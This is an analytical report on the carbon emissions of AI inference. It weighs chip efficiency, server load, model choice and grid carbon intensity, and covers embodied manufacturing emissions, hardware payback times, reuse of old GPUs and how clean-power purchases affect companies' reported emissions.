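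The independent evidence on Google's TPUs is about speed. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. At 20 tokens per second for each user, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, compared with 8,903 on a B200. The chips may draw different amounts of power, so similar speed doesn't mean similar energy use. Google says Ironwood is almost twice as power-efficient as the previous TPU and nearly 30 times as efficient as the first cloud version from 2018, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood*. A thirtyfold gain over seven years averages about 1.6 times a year. InferenceX now covers both Ironwood and Vera Rubin and includes joules per token among its metrics, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*.

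| Change of hardware | Models | Improvement factor | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 1.04 at low load, 1.18 at full load | Measured GPU energy |
| H100 to H200 | Llama, 1–8 billion parameters | 1.2 to 1.6 | Measured GPU energy |
| H100 to B200 | Many language models | 1.5 (median), 0.65 to 5.6 | Measured GPU energy |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | DeepSeek R1 | about 2 to 4 | CoreWeave's test, power set aside |
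| Hopper to GB300 | Three very large models | up to 10, 20 or 25 | NVIDIA's claim from InferenceX data |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | DeepSeek V4 Pro with agents | up to 30 | NVIDIA's own test |

### Why a busy chip uses less energy per token

The same H100 used 0.104 J per token at full load and 3.37 J with few requests, about 32 times as much. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. At 16 bits each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB. An H100 can read 3,350 GB per second, so one pass through the parameters takes nearly 5 milliseconds. With a single request, that limits the chip to about 210 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

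When a chip processes requests in a batch, it reads the parameters once to produce the next token for every request. Batching raises power, but by much less than it raises output. For example, a chip that draws 337 W and generates 100 tokens per second uses 3.37 J per token. If a large batch raises its power to 650 W and its output to 6,250 tokens per second, it uses 0.104 J per token. These powers and speeds are illustrative, but they match Bernhard's energy figures. A chip also draws some power regardless of how much work it does. Berget AI's B300 drew 236 W while idle.

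Larger batches make each user wait longer, and they need more memory because each request stores its own intermediate results. In a 2024 student project, *Characterizing the Carbon Impact of LLM Inference*, Lim, Pan and Zhou raised the batch size on an A100 from 1 to 22, the most that would fit. Emissions per token fell by a factor of 11, but the time per token doubled.

Adding a chip can save energy because memory limits how many requests can be processed at once. When Chung and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, one H100 could handle only 64 requests at a time. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. Some efficiency techniques also save energy only when a chip processes many requests together. With batches of 8 to 16 requests, 8-bit versions of models typically used 30% more energy than 16-bit versions, because converting between number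 formats took extra work. With 65 to 256 requests, they typically used 11% less.

### A quiet clean site and a busy dirty one

Load can outweigh a large difference between grids. An H100 at low load on a grid like France's emits about 31 g per million output tokens, counting only the GPU's electricity. The same chip at full load in India, where the grid is 20 times as carbon-intensive, emits about 19 g. Bernhard also warns that an underloaded region with clean power can emit more per token than a busy region with dirtier power.

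An almost empty machine uses 32 times as much energy as a full one for the same work, but a company with enough traffic has good reason to avoid running machines nearly empty. Chung and colleagues found a factor of 3 to 5 between small and large batches, probably because their smallest batches already contained several requests. The gap between well-run sites is smaller still. On average, Google's accelerators use only 1.4 times as much energy per prompt as those in its most efficient data centres. A difference of that size can outweigh the gap in grid carbon intensity between Texas and Germany, but not between Germany and France.

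A high figure per token is also a poor reason to move work away from the quiet site. In the illustrative example, going from 100 to 6,250 tokens per second adds 313 W, so each extra token takes 0.05 J. That is half the average for a full machine, because the quiet machine already uses much of the power that a full one does. A company with half-empty machines on a clean grid should send them more requests, as long as users can tolerate the delay.

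### Model and software

Choosing a different model can change energy use more than replacing the chip. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that on H100s, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 uses 7.3 times as much energy per token as the 1-billion-parameter version. Energy use also depends on how many parameters the model activates for each token, and a mixture-of-experts model activates only some of them. Chung and colleagues found that the conventional Qwen 3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 3 billion parameters.

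Neuralwatt's *Reviewing K3, DSv4F, and GLM5.2 Models for Real-world Energy Impact* reports the energy use of newer models over a day of traffic on the company's own hosting service. Per output token, Kimi K3 used 3.6 times as much energy as GLM 5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Flash used 0.19 times as much. Kimi K3 therefore used 19 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, though it is also the more capable model. The 65-fold spread that Jegham and colleagues estimated is larger but depends on their assumptions about hardware.

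Reasoning has a similar effect within a single model. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on a B200 and measured 95 J for a typical chat answer and 2,192 J, 23 times as much, for a science problem with reasoning switched on. The reasoning answers had 11 times as many tokens, and each token took 2.1 times as much energy because the long texts filled the memory and cut the largest possible batch from 512 requests to 128.

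Better software can reduce energy use without changing the model or the chip. In *TokenPowerBench*, two specialised serving programs used 25–40% less energy per token than the general-purpose Transformers library. That reduces energy use by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, about as much as a typical new generation of chips does.

### Google's year to May 2025

Google has published the only breakdown of this kind for a large commercial service. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better utilisation. Together these give a 32-fold reduction, which is nearly all of the fall, and the breakdown has no separate factor for new chips. The model improvements include mixture-of-experts designs, numbers with fewer bits, and small models trained to imitate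 larger ones. Google also uses a small model to draft several tokens at once for the main model to check.

Over the same period, the emissions intensity of the electricity fell by a factor of 1.4, from 135 to 94 g/kWh. Together with the energy savings, this cut the emissions from electricity 47-fold. Emissions from manufacturing and other sources fell 36-fold, mainly because each prompt took less machine time. The total fell 44-fold.

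Counted in halvings of electricity emissions, energy savings contributed 5.0 and cleaner electricity 0.5, or 9% of the reduction. Even 9% overstates the effect of the grids, because the figures of 135 and 94 g/kWh are market-based and so include Google's purchases of clean power. The location-based average for the grids behind its data centres fell only from 366 to 345 g/kWh, a factor of 1.06. By that measure, cleaner grids account for less than 2% of the reduction.

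Google didn't try to move all its computing to clean grids, so this doesn't show how much such a move could have saved. Going from 366 g/kWh to 33 g/kWh, as on a grid like France's, would have cut operational emissions 11-fold, which is half the factor Google attributes to one year of improvements to its models.

The median may exaggerate those improvements. It is the average for whichever model answers the middle prompt, so it can drop suddenly when traffic shifts to a lighter model. In the earlier example, with a light model at 0.2 Wh and a heavy one at 2 Wh, raising the light model's share of prompts from 40% to 60% cuts the median tenfold but the mean by only 28%, from 1.28 to 0.92 Wh. Without Google's mean, outsiders can't tell how much of the 33-fold drop came from such a shift. A prompt that now goes to a lighter model does cause fewer emissions, but the service as a whole may have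 improved much less.

### Where the claim holds

The table puts these factors side by side. The grid ratios use average carbon intensities, and the other factors are ratios of energy use.

| Change | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Distant grids: India to a French-style grid | 20 | 4.3 |
| Distant grids: Germany to a French-style grid | 10 | 3.3 |
| Similar grids: Texas to the US average | 1.1 | 0.2 |
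| Chip generation: A100 to H100 at full load | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Chip generation: H100 to B200, median | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Chip generation: H100 to B200, largest saving | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Utilisation: Google's average to its most efficient sites | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Utilisation: small to large batches | 3–5 | 1.6–2.3 |
| Utilisation: nearly empty to full H100 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Model choice: conventional to mixture-of-experts, similar size | 3.6 | 1.8 |
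| Model choice: Kimi K3 to DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 4.2 |
| A year of model and software work at Google | 33 | 5.0 |

Carbon intensity usually matters more than hardware efficiency when the grids differ widely in carbon intensity and the upgrade spans only one generation of chips. No measured saving from replacing the H100 with the B200 comes close to the ratio between the carbon intensities of Germany and France. This is less certain when a company replaces much older servers that can barely hold a very large model, because NVIDIA's claimed gains of 10 to 25 times may then be partly right.

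Efficiency can matter more than the grid when the grids being compared have similar emissions. Bernhard gives marginal emission rates of about 570 g/kWh for Dallas and 600 g/kWh for Atlanta at one point in the test, a ratio of 1.06. At those rates, an H100 in Atlanta at full load emits about 10% less per token than an A100 in Dallas. The average American data centre emits 1.57 times as much per kilowatt-hour of computing as the average European one, but a typical upgrade from H100s to B200s would almost exactly offset even that difference.

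The broader claim that the grid is the main influence on an answer's emissions has much less support. A company that runs a smaller model, switches off unnecessary reasoning or makes fuller use of its machines can cut emissions by as much as it would by moving to a much cleaner grid.

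## What remains when the electricity is clean?

A request that ran entirely on hydropower would still have embodied emissions from making the servers. These emissions are a very small share of the total on a coal-heavy grid, but they can be more than half of it on the cleanest grids.

### Emissions from making the hardware

Analysts usually estimate embodied emissions part by part. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, use this formula for a graphics card:

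*embodied emissions = processor area × emissions per cm² + memory × emissions per GB + a fixed amount for other parts*

The formula for manufacturing emissions uses 1.97 kg CO2e per square centimetre of processor, about 1.84 kg per gigabyte of memory, and 33 kg for the circuit board, heat sink, casing and transport of parts. An H100 has a processor of about 8.1 cm² and 80 GB of memory, so the formula gives 16 + 147 + 33 = 196 kg. Three quarters of that comes from the memory.

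The memory value is also the one analysts disagree about most. *EcoServe* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the fast memory in recent GPUs at 0.24 to 0.28 kg per gigabyte, about a seventh of the value Morand and colleagues use. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a cluster from used GPUs, also assume 0.24 kg per gigabyte for the H100. They estimate only 34 kg for its processor and memory together, plus 150 kg for the rest of the server, which several GPUs share.

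Estimates that start from a whole installation are much higher. *Green500* (2026) puts a research cluster of 80 H100 servers at 387 tonnes, including its network, storage and spare parts. The cluster seems to have four GPUs per server, which would make about 1,210 kg per GPU.

| Estimate | What it covers | Embodied emissions per GPU (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | H100 processor and memory, an eighth of a server | 53 |
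| Morand and colleagues' formula | H100 card | 196 |
| Berget AI | Data-centre GPU and its share of a server | 1,000 |
| *Green500* | H100 and its share of the whole cluster | 1,210 |

The highest estimate is 23 times the lowest. Part of this gap arises because the estimates count different equipment, and a cluster contains a lot besides GPUs. But the lowest estimate counts more equipment than the second one and is still much smaller, so the inputs matter too. Some of the inputs are old. Morand and colleagues take their processor value from Intel chips made in Ireland in 2016 and 2017, and their memory density is an average for 2015 to 2021. Finer manufacturing processes emit more per square centimetre, while newer memory stores more data in the same area, so these two errors probably push the estimate in opposite directions.

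None of these estimates includes the data centre building, but that is probably a small omission. Boyd's slides in *Cradle-to-gate of AI compute* (2024) reproduce a life-cycle assessment of a data centre running on renewable electricity, in which the servers have a larger carbon footprint than the building, racks and cabling.

The footprint of making a single GPU is also growing. Morand and colleagues found a steady rise across NVIDIA's workstation cards from 2013 to 2025, as processors got larger and memory grew by about 30% a year. Newer cards do more work, so this doesn't mean that each computation has a larger manufacturing footprint. Whether it does can depend on how chipmakers assemble the parts. In *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026) modelled a GPU with twice the computing units and twice the memory. Placing the added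 parts side by side raised total embodied emissions by 141%, and emissions per computing unit by about 20%. Stacking the parts raised the total by 89%, but lowered emissions per computing unit by about 5%.

### Dividing the total among requests

A request's share depends on how long it occupies the hardware and how many other requests are there at the same time:

*embodied emissions per request = embodied emissions of the hardware × (time used ÷ total working time) ÷ requests sharing it*

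*Green500* assumes that the cluster works constantly for six years, which gives 23 g per GPU-hour. A request that has one GPU to itself for ten seconds then accounts for 0.064 g. If 64 requests share the GPU for those ten seconds, each accounts for 0.001 g. If the cluster stands idle half the time, or is scrapped after three years, the same 387 tonnes are spread over half as many useful GPU-hours, so each accounts for 46 g.

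Larger batches and smaller models therefore reduce embodied emissions as well as electricity use, because each answer takes less machine time.

### The crossover intensity

At some carbon intensity, the electricity for a request emits exactly as much as making the hardware did. This crossover intensity is:

*crossover intensity = embodied emissions per request ÷ electricity per request*

Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 Wh of electricity and accounts for 0.010 g of Scope 1 and Scope 3 emissions. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, for example from backup generators, and Scope 3 covers its suppliers' emissions, including those from chip factories. If the whole 0.010 g came from manufacturing, it would amount to 0.010 g ÷ 0.00024 kWh, or about 42 g/kWh.

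Manufacturing the equipment accounts for about 0.34 g of the emissions from Berget AI's request to Kimi K3 in Sweden. The equipment uses about 4 Wh, or 4.6 Wh with cooling, so the crossover, where electricity emissions equal manufacturing emissions, is about 74 g/kWh. Calculating it from the company's own split between electricity and manufacturing gives about 65 g/kWh. The two results differ because the published numbers are rounded.

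The manufacturing share of the Swedish request is 34 times that of the Gemini prompt, yet the two crossovers differ by less than a factor of two. A heavier request takes more machine time, which raises its electricity use and its embodied emissions together. Dividing a machine's embodied emissions by its lifetime electricity use therefore also gives the crossover, without data on individual requests.

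The crossover therefore depends on the average power draw. At 800 W, instead of the roughly 270 W implied by the Swedish figures, it would fall from 74 to about 25 g/kWh. The table uses 800 W for two other estimates that lack a matching power figure. It also includes *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a model of the cost of storing AI-generated content, in which manufacturing adds 16% to a GPU's electricity emissions at 300 g/kWh.

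| Basis | Embodied emissions | Electricity | Crossover (g CO2e/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berget AI, Kimi K3 request | 0.34 g | 4.6 Wh | 74 |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 16% of electricity emissions | at 300 g/kWh | 48 |
| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini prompt | 0.010 g | 0.24 Wh | 42 |
| *Green500* | 23 g per GPU-hour | 0.8 kWh (assumed) | 29 |
| Cao and colleagues' 53 kg, over five years | 1.2 g per GPU-hour | 0.8 kWh (assumed) | 1.5 |

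Four of the five values lie between 29 and 74. The lowest value is based on a very small allowance for the server. If it were right, manufacturing would matter little on any grid. Google's figure deserves the most weight because the company knows its own hardware, how long it lasts and how heavily it is used.

### Which grids are clean enough

If the crossover is 42 g/kWh, manufacturing causes more than half of the footprint on any grid below that, such as France's or Sweden's. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) rounds a generic low-carbon mix to 25 g/kWh, which is also below the crossover. Ontario, at 45 to 65 g/kWh, is borderline because it is above Google's crossover but below the Swedish one.

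| Electricity | Carbon intensity (g CO2e/kWh) | Manufacturing share, crossover 42 | Manufacturing share, crossover 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish-style mix | 14 | 75% | 84% |
| Generic low-carbon mix | 25 | 63% | 75% |
| French-style mix | 33 | 56% | 69% |
| Ontario (higher value) | 65 | 39% | 53% |
| Brazil | 97 | 30% | 43% |
| US average | 300 | 12% | 20% |
| India | 660 | 6% | 10% |

Few data centres are on the cleanest of these grids, and on an ordinary grid electricity still accounts for most of the carbon footprint. *More than Carbon* (2025), a life-cycle assessment of the A100, attributes 96% of the climate impact of training GPT-4 to running the GPUs. Manufacturing mattered more for other kinds of environmental damage and was the main contributor in six of the study's 16 categories.

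Counting manufacturing narrows the gap between India's grid and a French-style one from a factor of 20 to about 9 with Google's crossover, (660 + 42) ÷ (33 + 42), and to 7 with the Swedish crossover. Further decarbonisation also saves less and less. Moving the median Gemini prompt from Indian to German electricity would avoid 0.082 g, but moving it from a French-style to a Swedish-style mix would avoid less than 0.005 g.

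### When a new accelerator pays back its footprint

Replacing a working accelerator with a more efficient one saves electricity but adds the emissions from making the new one. The emissions from making the old one have already happened, so they don't enter the decision. The time it takes to recover the new emissions is:

*payback time = embodied emissions of the new hardware ÷ (electricity saved per year × carbon intensity)*

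Suppose an H100 and its share of the server use 7,000 kWh a year, including cooling. Moving to a B200 typically cuts the electricity needed for the same work by 35%, which would save 2,450 kWh a year. The table compares two values for embodied emissions, 1,000 kg for a GPU with its share of a new server and 120 kg for a GPU alone, the latter used by Li and colleagues.

| Electricity | Emissions avoided per year (kg) | Payback for GPU and server share (1,000 kg) | Payback for GPU alone (120 kg) |
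|---|---|---|---|
| India (660 g/kWh) | 1,617 | 7 months | 4 weeks |
| Germany (320 g/kWh) | 784 | 15 months | 8 weeks |
| French-style (33 g/kWh) | 81 | 12 years | 18 months |
| Swedish-style (14 g/kWh) | 34 | 29 years | 3.5 years |

Uncertainty about embodied emissions matters most where electricity is cleanest. In India or Germany, the upgrade saves more emissions than it adds, whether a company replaces whole servers or only the GPUs. On a grid like France's, a company that has to buy whole servers would not offset the manufacturing emissions within a normal hardware life of about five years. If it can keep the old servers and replace only the GPUs, it offsets the manufacturing emissions in a year and a half, though new GPUs don't always fit into old servers.

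*Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) reports a similar result from simulations of a real computing centre in Sweden. Embodied emissions dominate there, so keeping servers longer lowers total emissions.

The calculation changes if a company has to buy chips to add capacity. Only the difference between the available chips' embodied emissions then counts, and an efficient chip is usually the better choice even on a clean grid.

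### Using fewer new servers

EcoServe is a planning system that accounts for both operational and embodied emissions when it assigns inference to hardware. Li and colleagues based it on the observation that GPUs use most of the electricity in an AI server, while the host, which here includes storage and the main circuit board, accounts for more than half of the embodied emissions. The host's processor was also mostly idle in their tests, at about 6% busy on average.

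The study measured the speed and power draw of several GPU types and a server processor on open models with 2 to 176 billion parameters. It combined these measurements with request records, some from a large cloud company, and simulated bigger clusters, which it compared with a cluster designed purely for speed.

| Strategy | What changes | Reduction in total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Idle host processors generate text for jobs that can wait | up to 25% |
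| Rightsize | Each job goes to the type of GPU that suits it | 15–30% |
| Reduce | Servers have less memory and storage | 12–29% |
| Recycle | Hosts stay for nine years and GPUs for three | about 17% |

The first three strategies together cut emissions by 47% on average, with little loss of speed. This figure seems to be for electricity with a carbon intensity of 261 g/kWh, roughly California's. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, the introduction gives 41% for recycling, and the abstract gives 47% as the maximum rather than the average. The comparison also overstates how much EcoServe would save an operator that already tries to save money or energy, because that operator has less waste to remove.

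Reusing host processors works because many jobs have no user waiting. In two commercial services, such jobs took up 21% and 45% of capacity on average. Giving some of them to host processors at busy times cut the number of GPUs needed for this work by a factor of 1.32. But host processors often use more energy per token than GPUs. On a clean grid, the emissions avoided by making fewer GPUs outweigh those from the extra electricity. On a fossil-heavy grid they may not, so EcoServe sends the work back to the GPUs.

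Rightsizing mixes old and new chips. In one simulation, 30 H100s and 17 A100s matched the output of a cluster that used 35 servers for prompts and 8 for generating text. In many text-generation tasks, the A100 used less energy and had lower embodied emissions than the H100, because much of the H100's capacity sat idle.

The recycling result comes from a simple ten-year model. It assumes that a host has 800 kg of embodied emissions and a GPU has 120 kg, that electricity emits 600 kg in the first year, and that GPU efficiency doubles every three and a half years. An operator who replaces everything every four years buys three hosts and three GPUs in ten years. If the operator instead keeps hosts for nine years and GPUs for three, it buys two hosts and four GPUs. The second schedule saves 680 kg of embodied emissions and about 290 kg from electricity. By this calculation, the saving is 15% of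 the total, close to the 16% that Li and colleagues report.

Most of the benefit comes from keeping the host. Replacing GPUs every three years instead of four requires one extra GPU, which adds 120 kg of emissions but saves 290 kg from electricity. On a grid with a tenth of the carbon intensity, the same electricity saving would avoid only 29 kg, so the faster replacement would raise emissions.

### A second life for old GPUs

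If manufacturing causes most of the emissions on a clean grid, running old GPUs there seems more sensible than making new ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with DumpsterCluster, a system of 128 V100s, which Nvidia launched three generations before the B200. They bought every part used, wrote their own software to split a model across many small GPUs, and ran the cluster for a year. The cluster would now cost about $22,000 to build, compared with $600,000 for a server with eight B200s. Only eight of the 58 faults that year required a replacement part.

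The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 70B with long prompts and short answers. They counted the emissions from manufacturing the V100s in two ways. One method spreads all of these emissions over five more years of use, and the other counts none of them because the GPUs would otherwise have been thrown away.

| Electricity | Eight B200s (g CO2e per million tokens) | 128 V100s, manufacturing counted | 128 V100s, manufacturing set to zero |
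|---|---|---|---|
| China (584 g/kWh) | 24.6 | 1,015 | 985 |
| United States (393 g/kWh) | 15.3 | 639 | 610 |
| Brazil (97 g/kWh) | 4.3 | 194 | 165 |
| Wind farm (10 g/kWh) | 0.6 | 46 | 17 |

The old V100 GPUs emit about 40 times as much carbon per token as the new B200s on American or Chinese electricity. On wind power, with manufacturing emissions set to zero, they still emit 28 times as much. The absolute amounts are then small, but new hardware would still be better. Cao and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that reusing old GPUs makes environmental sense with low-carbon power.

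The size of the gap depends on the task. For the 70B model with short prompts and long answers, it falls to about 17 on US electricity. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it is only 3.7 with long prompts but 43 with long answers. The V100 figures may be too low, because they imply that each GPU draws about 72 W, including cooling, although the chip is rated at 300 W. If the GPUs drew more, the gap would be wider.

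Higher estimates of manufacturing emissions only slightly improve the case for the old GPUs. If making each B200 emitted 1,000 kg and it then ran at full load for five years, the V100s would emit less on the 70B model only with electricity below about 1 g/kWh, which no grid achieves. On the smaller model with long prompts, the threshold would be about 12 g/kWh, so a V100 cluster beside a wind farm or hydropower plant could emit slightly less than the B200s.

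DumpsterCluster also shows, in an extreme case, that the grid does not always matter more than the chips. Its V100s on wind power emit about as much per token as B200s on the US grid, although the US grid is 39 times as carbon-intensive as wind power. Three generations of hardware can therefore change emissions per token as much as almost any change of grid, at least for a large model that old GPUs can barely hold.

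### If data centres keep growing

Manufacturing will account for a larger share of emissions if grids get cleaner faster than factories do. In an Allianz scenario where computing demand keeps growing and power supplies decarbonise quickly, electricity's share of AI emissions falls from more than 70% today to around half by 2030, while embodied emissions from servers, chips and infrastructure approach 50%. Slower progress on the grids would leave electricity with a larger share.

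Growth also raises manufacturing's share of the emissions in a company's annual accounts, because these normally include all the emissions from making a server in the year the company buys it. Suppose servers last five years. A company whose fleet stays the same size buys a fifth of it each year, so its annual manufacturing emissions equal the amount that the per-request method spreads over the year's work. If the fleet grows by 15% a year, manufacturing emissions are about 1.3 times that amount, and at 50% growth they are 1.9 times. On a grid at the crossover intensity, where manufacturing is half of each request's footprint, manufacturing would be about two thirds of the annual total for a company whose fleet grows by 50% a year.

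*Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* simulates the cumulative emissions of computing centres. They flatten out when a centre stays the same size, because servers and electricity both improve. With 15% growth they rise considerably, and expansion contributes more to the increase than any other factor in the model.

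## Do clean power purchases count?

Google's median Gemini prompt emits 0.033 g CO2e if the company's purchases of clean power count towards its footprint, and 0.093 g if they don't. The prompt uses 0.24 Wh on the same machines either way.

Most large companies calculate their emissions by the rules of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a non-profit standards organisation. The rules put emissions from purchased electricity in a category called Scope 2. Since 2015, the rules have required companies to calculate Scope 2 emissions by two methods, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where a company operates. Market-based accounting uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has contracted to buy.

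### Certificates and power purchase agreements

Electricity from a wind farm mixes with all other electricity on the grid, so a company can't arrange to receive only that farm's power. It can instead buy certificates that let it claim the farm's output, known as renewable energy certificates in the United States and guarantees of origin in Europe. A registry issues one certificate for each megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh) that a renewable plant generates, and the plant's owner can sell it separately from the electricity. A company that buys and cancels a certificate may count one megawatt-hour of its own use as renewable, normally with zero emissions, and nobody else may then claim the megawatt-hour the plant generated.

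A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract, often for 10 to 20 years, to buy a plant's output at an agreed price, usually along with its certificates. If a company signs one before the plant exists, the developer can use the promised income to borrow the money to build it. Buying only the certificates of a plant that has been running for decades gives its owner extra money but probably doesn't lead anyone to build another.

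A company also needs a carbon intensity for any electricity that its purchases don't cover. This should be the residual mix, the average for all the electricity on the grid that nobody has claimed. If no residual mix is available, the current rules let the company use the ordinary grid average.

### One data centre, counted both ways

Suppose a grid generates 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh, millions of kilowatt-hours) a year. Old hydropower plants supply 400 GWh, and gas plants that emit 500 g/kWh supply 600 GWh, so the average is 300 g/kWh. A data centre on this grid uses 100 GWh. Its owner could buy certificates from the hydropower plants, or sign a PPA for a new wind farm that generates 100 GWh a year and replaces the same amount of gas power. The table counts hydro and wind power as zero-emission.

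| Annual emissions (tonnes CO2) | No purchases | Certificates from old hydropower | PPA for a new wind farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 300,000 | 300,000 | 250,000 |
| Data centre, location-based | 30,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Data centre, market-based | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All other users, market-based | 270,000 | 300,000 | 250,000 |

Buying the hydropower certificates moves 30,000 tonnes of emissions from the data centre's accounts to those of the other users, as the emissions intensity of their residual mix rises from 300 to 333 g/kWh. The power stations emit as much as before. If the other users keep calculating their emissions from the grid average, they report only 270,000 tonnes, and nobody's market-based accounts include the other 30,000.

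The wind farm cuts emissions by 50,000 tonnes. Location-based accounting credits the data centre with only 5,000 tonnes of that cut, because the grid's average emissions rate falls for every user. A company that investors judge by its location-based figure therefore has little reason to pay for a wind farm, and this is the main argument for market-based accounting. But the market-based figure is zero whether the company finances a wind farm or buys certificates from an old dam, so a company that only wants a low figure will choose whichever is cheaper.

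### Google's figures for the same prompt

Elsworth and colleagues start from Google's location-based average of 345 g/kWh for 2024 and subtract 251 g for purchases of clean power, which leaves the market-based 94 g. With these values, the emissions of the 0.24 Wh prompt are:

*market-based: 0.00024 kWh × 94 g/kWh + 0.010 g = 0.033 g*

*location-based: 0.00024 kWh × 345 g/kWh + 0.010 g = 0.093 g*

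The 0.010 g covers manufacturing and Google's direct emissions, and is the same in both figures. Google publicises the market-based figure, 0.03 g.

For the electricity alone, the two methods differ by a factor of 3.7. That is slightly more than the 3.5-fold difference in carbon intensity between India's grid and the average European one, and much more than the typical 1.5-fold energy saving from replacing an H100 with a B200. Anyone who compares Google's 0.03 g with a location-based estimate for another company's model could easily conclude that Google's chips are more efficient, when the difference comes from its electricity contracts.

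The accounting method changes other results too. Manufacturing and direct emissions make up 31% of the prompt's market-based footprint but only 11% of its location-based one. The 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt that Google reported for the year to May 2025 is about 35-fold with location-based figures.

Both of Google's factors are averages for all its data centres, so a prompt that runs in a coal-heavy region gets the same value as one that runs on hydropower. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* describes a more detailed calculation for business customers. For the location-based figure, Google multiplies the electricity used at each site in each hour by the grid's average carbon intensity in that hour. For the market-based figure, it reduces that figure according to the share of renewable electricity in its supply for the region in the previous year.

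Suppose that share is 80%, and the grid emits 500 g/kWh at midnight and 200 g/kWh at noon. The market-based values are then 100 and 40 g/kWh. The midnight value gets the full 80% reduction even if all the purchased electricity is solar. Google suggests that customers use market-based figures in annual reports but considers hourly location-based figures more suitable for choosing where and when to run software.

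Clean power purchases can reverse a comparison between two places. In the Canadian test, the Ontario machine's emissions were 64% lower than the Alberta machine's at Alberta's current carbon intensity. If the Alberta machine's owner bought certificates for about two thirds of its electricity and counted the rest at the grid average, the Alberta machine would have the lower market-based emissions. Neither grid would change unless the money led somebody to build a new plant.

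### The gap in company reports

Clarity AI's *Data-Center Power Has Quadrupled* (2026) compares market-based and location-based Scope 2 emissions for a fixed sample of software and services companies, a group that includes most of the largest data-centre operators. The median company reported market-based emissions 41% below its location-based ones in 2021 and 76% below in 2024. Google's factors imply a similar gap of 73% for 2024, up from 63% for 2023.

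If the gap between a company's location-based and market-based emissions widened from 41% to 76%, its market-based emissions could stay the same even though its location-based emissions grew about 2.5-fold.

Clarity AI sells sustainability data to investors, and its article warns them that low market-based figures can hide climate risk. The company therefore benefits if investors distrust the figures other companies publish, though its result is believable because Google's gap is similar. The median gives a small software firm the same weight as a giant data-centre operator, so it can't be applied to the industry's total emissions.

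Clarity AI misleadingly describes the reported emissions as 76% below companies' "actual grid consumption". Both figures are calculated from the same electricity use, and the location-based one uses the grid's average emissions, not a record of which plants supplied a building. The gap measures how much clean power companies have claimed, not how much of it comes from plants that exist because of their purchases.

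### Do purchases add new power plants?

This is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what developers would have built without a particular contract. In a June 2026 open letter to the GHG Protocol, the environmental group Clean Air Task Force (2026) and other signatories argued that companies can reach zero Scope 2 emissions using only plants that already existed or would probably have been built anyway. They blame rules that let companies match purchases across wide areas and long periods, and use certificates from old plants and plants that governments require. They say that in many places, companies can meet an enormous demand for certificates under these rules without adding any clean generation beyond what markets and grid planners would have delivered.

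The signatories are campaigning for stricter rules, and their argument shows what the current rules allow, not how often it happens. A power purchase agreement (PPA) for an unbuilt wind farm is much more likely to add capacity than a certificate from an old dam. But the developer might have found another buyer, so the PPA adds capacity only if the project would otherwise have failed or been smaller.

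Recent market conditions support both sides. John Powers, a former renewables executive at Schneider Electric, said in Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* that fewer companies had signed power purchase agreements for wind and solar in 2026, partly because demand from data centres had pushed up prices. Higher prices should encourage developers to build more. But if data-centre companies are outbidding other buyers for the same projects, some of their contracts only change who can claim the electricity.

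Market-based figures therefore combine purchases that probably cut emissions with others that almost certainly don't. Google's factor of 94 g/kWh would be the same whether all of its contracts or none of them had financed new plants.

### Matching by the hour and by place

The current rules require companies to match certificates to their electricity use "as close as possible" in time, which in practice usually means within the same year. They also treat large areas as a single market, so a data centre in Virginia can use certificates from a wind farm in Texas, although their grids are separate and can exchange little power.

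In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed two changes. The first, hourly matching, would require large organisations to use certificates for electricity generated in the same hour as their consumption. The second, deliverability, would require that the electricity could plausibly reach the place of use. According to the law firm Linklaters, if the plant is on another grid, a company could show this with evidence of transmission capacity between neighbouring grids or with contracts for physical delivery.

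Hourly matching would make a big difference to data centres because they run day and night. Suppose the data centre in the example signs a PPA for a 100 GWh solar farm instead of the wind farm. For simplicity, assume the solar farm generates evenly for eight hours a day and not at all for the other sixteen.

| | Annual matching | Hourly matching |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use covered by solar certificates (GWh) | 100 | 33 |
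| Use not covered (GWh) | 0 | 67 |
| Market-based emissions, rest counted as gas power (tonnes CO2) | 0 | about 33,000 |

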